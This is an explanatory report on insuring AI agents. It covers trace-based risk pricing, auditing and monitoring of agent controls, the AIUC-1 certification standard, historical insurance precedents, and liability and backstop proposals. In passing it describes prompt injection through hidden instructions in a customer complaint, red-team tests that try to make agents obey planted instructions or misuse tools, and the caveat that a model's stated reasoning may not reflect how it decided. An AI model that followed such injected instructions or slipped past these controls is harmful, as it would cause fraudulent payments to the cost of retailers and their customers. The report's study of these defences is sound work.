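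The risk of the whole task, R, is 60 percent of the average action's risk plus 40 percent of the average among the riskiest actions. The estimated chance of failure is

1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its likely cost. The policy's deductible and limit determine how much of the loss the insurer pays. The cost depends on the customer. Xu and colleagues assume average assets at risk of $2,000 for a customer whose agent mostly reads documents and $250,000 for one whose agent handles finances.

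In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions have no risk. Editing the program scores 0.081, and changing the database without a trial run scores 0.621. R is 0.290, so the estimated chance of failure is 22.1 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because it includes a charge for very bad outcomes.

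Small choices change this result considerably. The example uses only the riskiest action in the second part of R, while the paper's general loss model averages the riskiest fifth, which would be two actions here. Averaging those two would reduce the chance of failure to about 13 percent and the expected loss to about $3,800.

Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs a software company $80. Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one database change when a review costs so much less. The score is more useful as a trigger for that review, because the system can calculate it just before the agent makes the change.

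In the paper's most impressive result, a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for every customer missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while trace-based prices missed it by $569. But the simulation is largely circular because it uses each task's hidden failure probability both to generate the agent's behaviour, with some noise, and to calculate the loss that the method has to predict. Real logs may be much less informative about risk.

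Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. They set prices using all but one type of customer, then tested them on the type left out. For financial customers, the hardest type, the average error fell from $6,080 with a single price to $1,890. The agents' behaviour was real, but the researchers assigned the dollar losses using their own rules, so the test mainly shows that the method matches those rules.

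One experiment compared the score with real outcomes on 5,000 coding tasks. The score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls did so 67.6 percent of the time. Neither is a strong predictor, and most failed coding tasks would not lead to an insurance claim. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because customers and claims adjusters can see how it works.

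An expert review only moderately supports the rules. The reviewer kept 295 of 300 proposed labels, but rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in 53.7 percent of cases and partly sound in the rest.

The method looks more promising for deciding which tasks a person should review. Xu and colleagues simulated a policy of reviewing a coding task only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This policy sent 18.8 percent of tasks to review and cut the average loss among the worst 5 percent of tasks by 72 percent, to $3,069. Reviewing every task in which an agent used a dangerous tool covered 25.7 percent of tasks and reduced that average to $5,018. These loss figures also come from the researchers' rules.

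Accurate prices alone did not reduce losses in the experiments, because the simulated customers never made their agents safer to get a lower premium. The paper therefore doesn't test whether lower premiums for safer agents could correct underinvestment.

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. When each premium included 30 percent of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 percent of simulations. Including 100 percent of that average loss raised the share to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought insurance. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance.

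Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined role, such as an agent that handles refunds with fixed permissions. They derive how many past tasks an insurer needs before prices based on agent logs reliably outperform a single price. That number grows in proportion to the number of features the insurer tracks in the logs, and it quadruples if those features explain half as much of the variation in losses. An agent that can do almost anything has no fixed list of features, so they regard it as uninsurable.

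The derivation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. A model update can make that assumption false, and so can a criminal who learns which actions look harmless. For example, reading a complaint that contains hidden instructions scores zero, so the score rises only when the agent starts to act on them.

### Enforcing controls during the policy year

Enforcement starts with the insurance application, in which the retailer lists its agents. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether each agent recommends actions or carries them out, and whether the person responsible for it can explain its main safeguards.

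An auditor then inspects the agent's settings and tries actions that those settings should block. Trout and colleagues recommend two rounds, with time between them for the retailer to fix any problems. The insurer can write the results into the policy as conditions, for example that a person must approve every refund above $50.

During the year, the model provider could report which version of the model the retailer uses, whether its content filter is on and which tools the agent calls. If the retailer connected a new payment tool and later dropped the approval step, the insurer would see calls to an unfamiliar tool and then large refunds without approvals. AIUC recommends rechecking only the affected controls after such a change. The insurer could give the retailer a week to restore the approvals before raising its premium.

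After a loss, investigators need to know what the agent read and did. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same prompts on the underlying model to see whether the model or the retailer's settings caused the failure. But if the attacker's instructions were on an outside web page, they may have disappeared. AIUC warns against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, because that account may not match how the model reached its decision. AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results.

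An insurer that finds the retailer broke a policy condition may refuse the claim. If the application contained a serious falsehood, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which cancels it from the start. Either penalty can leave the retailer's customers without compensation. Refusal can also be out of proportion, for example if the approval step was off but every fraudulent refund was below $50. A milder rule might raise the deductible from $25,000 to $100,000 while a required control is off. The retailer would still have a reason to maintain the control, and the policy would still pay for large losses.

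An insurer can check some controls much more reliably than others.

| Control | What an insurer can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and payment limits | The settings, and whether they block a forbidden action | Agents and accounts that the company didn't list |
| Approval rules | Whether someone approved each large payment | Whether that person looked at it |
| Logs | Whether they match bank and order records | Actions that left no record elsewhere |
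| Resistance to prompt injection | How often known attacks succeed | New attacks |

To check these things, the insurer needs access to the company's settings or reports from its model provider. To test approvals, it could plant a dangerous request among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Trout and colleagues argue that monitoring already works in cyber insurance. They report that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios averaging 29 percent below the market's. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70 percent among insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. Both comparisons are weak evidence that insurers prevented losses, because low loss ratios can reflect luck or higher prices, and insured businesses may differ from others in ways besides having insurance.

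### Privacy, cost and small companies

Full logs contain customers' messages and addresses, so storing a copy with the insurer gives attackers another place to steal them from. For routine monitoring, the insurer could rely on daily totals of refunds, approvals and blocked actions alone. The retailer would keep the detailed logs and release the relevant part after a claim.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for small companies. If a small retailer pays a $5,000 premium and a quarter goes to expenses and profit, the insurer has at most $1,250 for everything from sales to administration, which is too little to pay for a red team.

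Shared products could make testing affordable. If 1,000 small retailers use the same agent product, a $100,000 test costs $100 per retailer. The insurer would then need to check only each retailer's permissions and refund limit, which software could do. Trout and colleagues expect model providers to supply much of this information. But an insurer that saves money this way also concentrates its risk in one product.

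### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1, the standard behind the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's insurance, combines an audit with repeated technical tests. The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Many, such as those on copyright and on telling people they are talking to an AI, have little to do with security.

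For the retailer's agent, the most important requirement is to restrict unsafe tool calls. Under the standard, a company should allow only approved tools, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log every call. The standard does not specify the limits. Human approval for sensitive actions and a way for users to pause or stop the agent are both optional.

The standard requires outside testing at least every three months. Testers try to make the agent follow planted instructions, misuse its tools, produce harmful or off-topic replies, and invent facts. These requirements do not include an acceptable failure rate, although Trout and colleagues report that certification depends on meeting set benchmarks. An insurer would need the measured failure rate to set a price, because two agents that pass could differ greatly in risk.

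According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC helps the company fix gaps and runs the technical tests, and the auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that certification may take 5 to 10 weeks for a company that already has AI governance in place.

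AIUC updates the standard every quarter. This helps the tests keep up with new attacks but makes certificates from different quarters harder to compare. An insurer studying whether certification reduces claims would have to record which version of the standard each customer had passed.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks. They find that AIUC-1 is the only one with set performance benchmarks, but that it is also more rigid and burdensome than the others. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC.

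In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC is independent of the companies it tests, but it earns money when they pass. Zeltser adds that a company chooses its own auditor and decides which of its agents to certify, so buyers should check that the certificate covers the agent and tools they plan to use.

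AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost AIUC money when certified agents failed. But outside insurers carry the risk on its policies, so AIUC's incentive to certify strictly depends on how much of the loss it shares. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a careless company whose expected claims exceed its premium by $200,000. AIUC still gains $30,000 by accepting the company if it bears a tenth of that shortfall, but loses $50,000 if it bears half. A company that buys only the certificate creates no insurance losses for AIUC.

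One advantage of combining the roles is that AIUC can use what it learns from claims to improve its tests. The outside insurers could protect themselves by making AIUC share more of the losses or by having someone else repeat a sample of its tests. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a company's own judgment. It also warns that relying on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests overlooked a flaw, many certified agents could share it.

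It is not yet clear whether certified agents fail less often. AIUC's submission gives no failure rates for certified or uncertified agents, and comparing the two could mislead because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. AIUC could test agents with attacks the companies had not seen, both before and after it helps them fix gaps, and publish the results. Insurers could then check whether the agents that improved most also had fewer claims.

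## Lessons from other insured risks and proposals for AI

AIUC-1 certificates are too new to show whether an insurer's standards make AI agents safer. But insurers have applied standards, inspections and discounts to older risks for more than a century, and scholars disagree about how often these methods reduced harm.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take the optimistic view. In a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper, they argue that regulation requires information that is expensive to collect. Government regulators have no general advantage in collecting it, and their pay doesn't depend on their performance. Insurers already keep large databases of claims and, as a Jotwell review of the paper explains, competition gives them a reason to reduce risk.

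Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 to make the retailer's agent safer, which lowers expected claims by $30,000 a year. If the premium stays the same, the insurer comes out ahead in the second year. But a rival can offer the safer retailer a lower premium after the first year, when the insurer has recovered only $30,000 of its $50,000.

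Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible is simply less insurance, so insurers deserve no credit for the care it restores. The earlier example supports this, since the retailer spends $41,000 on security with a $1 million deductible but $216,000 with no insurance. Trout answers that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests. The historical cases therefore need to show that insured people or companies became safer than they would have been without insurance.

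### Electrical fires

According to Trout and colleagues, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. An insurer that tested every socket and switch itself would have paid the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit. The joint laboratory let all insurers rely on the same tests, and an inspector or a shopkeeper only had to look for the UL mark.

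Legal requirements came later. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts model safety codes. CSIS reports that state and local governments almost always adopt such codes. Electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico now require certain products to be certified by UL or another approved body. These requirements also apply to builders who have no insurance and so can't be influenced by a premium discount.

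A recent example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 percent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

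Insurers can't take credit for all of that. Electrical codes mostly govern new wiring, so many older homes never got the device, and other safety improvements probably contributed. Insurers also no longer fund UL. Their clearest contribution was creating the laboratory, and nobody knows how soon manufacturers or governments would have created one without them.

### Anesthesia

After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project. Insurers supplied confidential files on closed claims. The project analysed them to find out what had gone wrong and recommended safer practices. Anesthesiologists who adopted these practices got 15 to 25 percent off their premiums.

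Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to about 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say that many people regard the project and the work of mutual insurers as a major cause. But they don't compare anesthesiologists who followed the recommendations with similar ones who didn't. Monitoring equipment, drugs and training also improved during those decades, and would have saved some of these patients anyway.

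The claims also provide some evidence. Death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56 percent of claims in the 1970s and 32 percent by the 1990s. If the number of other claims stayed the same, these claims fell by about 63 percent. But their share would also have fallen if patients had sued more often over minor injuries. Premiums fell relative to those of other doctors, which suggests that something specific to anesthesia had changed. That could have been the project, the new monitors or both.

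The discounts were no larger than the best ones in cyber insurance. The project differed because it had claims files that showed how patients were harmed, and because the doctors' own professional society helped spread its advice. An insurer that offers 25 percent off for controls it has never compared with claims is copying only the discount, which is the easiest part.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators had liability insurance before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, now employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout cites evidence that the insurer makes a serious effort to control risk, but liability insurance was not enough to prevent the 1979 accident.

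The accident also left operators with large uninsured losses of their own and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They later linked it to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and their inspection results affect their premiums. Serious incidents have since declined sharply.

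Government pressure contributed to this success. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke the owner's licence. Less helpfully, the industry's common interest led other plant owners to press for a settlement when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to emerge.

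Since 1975, the law has required operators to share the losses from a major accident at any American plant, but this was not enough to produce this system. Operators formed no effective joint safety body until a major accident happened. Trout notes that they contribute only after an accident, whereas a mutual collects premiums in advance.

### Cases where insurers failed

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders for misconduct. According to Trout's summary, Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers who sell it often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct.

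In 2015, Talesh, who later studied cyber insurance, examined insurance that protects employers against claims by their employees. He found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them create fairer workplaces. An insurer could make the same mistake with AI agents by helping the retailer rewrite its terms of service while leaving its refund limit unchanged.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths and found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Yet other research suggests insurers can reduce this effect by monitoring how people drive. In a study by Jin and Vasserman, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 percent safer.

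Pollution insurance has also had mixed results. Trout cites studies in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution increased harm or reduced it only slightly, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. Insurers had more to lose from a single spill, so they had more reason to inspect.

Advocates tend to leave out the cases where insurance failed. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual, UL and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They say the highway institute contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile during the twentieth century, but insurers founded it only in 1959. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Trout was a consultant to it. Trout's longer academic article does discuss the failures. But nobody has drawn a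 representative sample of insured risks, so we can't tell from these cases how often insurers succeed.

### Do AI agents meet the conditions for success?

The successful cases more often had a stable hazard, shared data, clear liability, and either few insurers or a joint institution such as UL or a mutual. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

The hazards of AI agents change much faster than those of electrical wiring. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI systems go through a full cycle of development and use in about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. They see the short cycle as a chance to learn faster, but say that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set standards. Excessive permissions are a more stable hazard because they remain dangerous when the model changes.

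Insurers could share data on AI failures but are mostly not required to. Trout and colleagues report that American antitrust law lets insurers pool claims data, so the main obstacle is that each insurer hopes to profit from its own data. They add that data on AI mistakes is less sensitive than data on cyberattacks, because a record of wrong answers doesn't help criminals. That is true of ordinary refund errors, but the text of a successful prompt injection could help the next attacker.

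Liability is unclear, especially between deployers and model providers. The last condition depends on whom the insurer covers. A handful of model providers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. Thousands of retailers buying small policies from competing insurers look more like insured drivers, except that their insurers don't monitor them.

### Clearer and stricter liability

An insurer has no reason to prevent harm its policyholder isn't liable for. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) explains that liability rules also drive demand for insurance in many industries. Liability reform therefore has to come first if insurers are to reduce harm to outsiders.

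Weil and colleagues propose strict liability for some AI harms. Courts might also hold a company liable for harm its agent does, as they hold employers liable for harm employees do on the job. The retailer would then have to pay for its agent's mistakes even if it had supervised the agent well.

They would also expand punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to cover risks too large to insure. Suppose a company recklessly lets an agent control electrical equipment, and the agent causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 billion blackout. A court could add $10 million, the expected cost of the blackout. But the court would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen, and other scholars want to limit punitive damages because unpredictable awards are hard to insure.

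The main objection to strict liability is that it doesn't help when the liable company can't pay. Strict liability could also discourage companies from using agents whose benefits they can't fully capture. Nuclear law makes claims easier to insure by directing them all to the plant operator. Doing the same for AI agents could give everyone else who affects the risk less reason to reduce it, unless the liable company could recover money from them by contract.

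Several recent bills would instead reduce liability for companies that pass an independent check. CSIS describes the main measures as they stood in about August 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have set rules for compensating victims |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026 | Licensed checks from July 2027 that count as evidence in lawsuits |
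| Ohio House Bill 628 | In committee | Courts presume that a company that passed a check is not liable |
| California Senate Bill 813 | Proposed | Certified systems get protection from liability |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Signed in July 2026 | Developers of advanced AI report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released in June 2026 | Large developers of advanced AI undergo an independent audit every six months |

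Protection from liability could make companies less careful. In the earlier example, a retailer spends $347,000 on security if it is liable for its customers' losses and $216,000 if it isn't. If passing a check removed that liability, the check would have to require the additional $131,000 of security just to keep customers as safe as before. CSIS supports such checks, and its study received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

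### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is meant for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. American states used it for workplace injuries early in the twentieth century, after making employers' liability clearer. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, partly because of insurers' inspectors and safety engineers and partly because of better machinery.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. Trout would require it only of the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and they would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. He would not let them use a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. CSIS compares a captive to a partition in the company's own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using captives.

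The main objection is that insurers may refuse to sell the required cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to fail above roughly $500 million. He suggests the government could then threaten to make insurers cover the risk jointly.

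Trout's proposal would leave out the small developer with $3 million in assets and $10 million in possible liabilities. He expects little benefit from making many companies buy modest policies, because insurers would put less effort into each one. In the earlier calculation, compulsory insurance improved the developer's security only if the premium reflected more than 30 percent of the change in expected loss. Lawmakers could require insurance only for agents that can move large sums or read sensitive records, and require insurers to check those permissions. The bills that CSIS describes rely mainly on audits and reporting, not compulsory insurance.

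### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and a state backstop

A mutual insurer owned by model providers would address the lack of cover for very large losses and the weak incentive to pay for safety research that competitors can copy. If five providers share losses equally and one causes a $10 billion loss, each pays $2 billion. This sharing weakens each provider's incentive to be careful, but gives it a strong reason to inspect the others before a loss occurs.

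Those inspections would require competitors to reveal sensitive information to one another, and antitrust law could be an obstacle. The members might also agree on a low standard or hide embarrassing findings. Trout argues that a well-designed insurance requirement could push the companies into a mutual and protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. This is only a proposal so far. The companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it is far from being able to police its members as the nuclear institute does.

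Catastrophe bonds, which provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, could bring in some money from outside the insurance industry. Some researchers also hope that the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. But investors know much less about AI models than the models' providers do, so someone would still have to assess the risk for them. The bonds would also need an agreed definition of an AI catastrophe, and there isn't one yet.

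Some losses may be too large for any private arrangement to cover. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Loan contracts required this cover, so major construction projects stopped and airlines grounded planes. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by committing the government to pay part of very large losses. But Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful.

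Some favor insuring AI on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly pays about $13 billion more, and the government deals with the rest. An AI version might have a $500 million private layer and a $20 billion industry layer, so a $50 billion loss would cost the government $29.5 billion. Because the industry would pay before the government, it would still have a reason to prevent the loss.

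CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. A law would have to define which failures count and who decides. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the malware was an act of war, with $1.4 billion at stake. The existing terrorism insurance programme covers cyberattacks only if the government certifies them as terrorism, so it would exclude an accidental model failure.

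A backstop may also be unnecessary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop. CSIS replies that in that case a backstop would never pay out, so it would cost nothing. But a government promise to cover losses can make companies less careful even if it never pays. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect.

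### Incident reporting

Insurers can't learn from failures that companies hide. CSIS proposes requiring companies to report severe incidents and letting them report minor ones voluntarily to an anonymous database, as do Trout and colleagues. Aviation has had a voluntary reporting system since 1976. It removes names from reports, gives people who file them some protection from punishment, and receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

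The main objections to having companies report failures are that reporting burdens them and that people could use the reports to sue them. A company that fears lawsuits might avoid looking for failures. CSIS suggests protecting reports from use in lawsuits, but this could make it harder for victims to prove what happened.

The Illinois law requires reports from developers of the most advanced models, not from every retailer that uses an agent. Insurers would also need to know how many agents are in use. A hundred retailers reporting fraudulent refunds in a year would be a rate of 10 percent if 1,000 retailers use such agents, but 0.1 percent if 100,000 do. Insurers could collect some of this information by recording which customers have agents and what those agents can do.

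CSIS also proposes a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI losses. Lloyd's began requiring similar declarations for cyber losses in 2020. Some insurers added exclusions as a result, but customers could at least see which losses they had to insure separately.

### Direct security rules

Governments could require companies to secure their agents, which would protect outsiders even where liability is weak and insurers don't check anything. Ben-Shahar and Logue make the usual objection that regulators know too little. A rule requiring every retailer to spend $347,000 on security would suit the retailer in the example, but a smaller one whose failures would cost everyone $1 million in total should spend only about $41,000.

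Rules about what an agent can do would avoid much of this problem. A government could require a payment cap, a log of every transaction, and backups that the agent can't delete. Each company could choose a cap that fits its business. Like the access limits that insurers could require, these rules would stay useful when models changed.

Current legislation mostly doesn't address how organizations secure AI agents. Illinois and New York require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits, but don't license the auditors or attach legal consequences to the results. The federal draft would license auditors and fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how companies use AI. The European Union has postponed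 its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.
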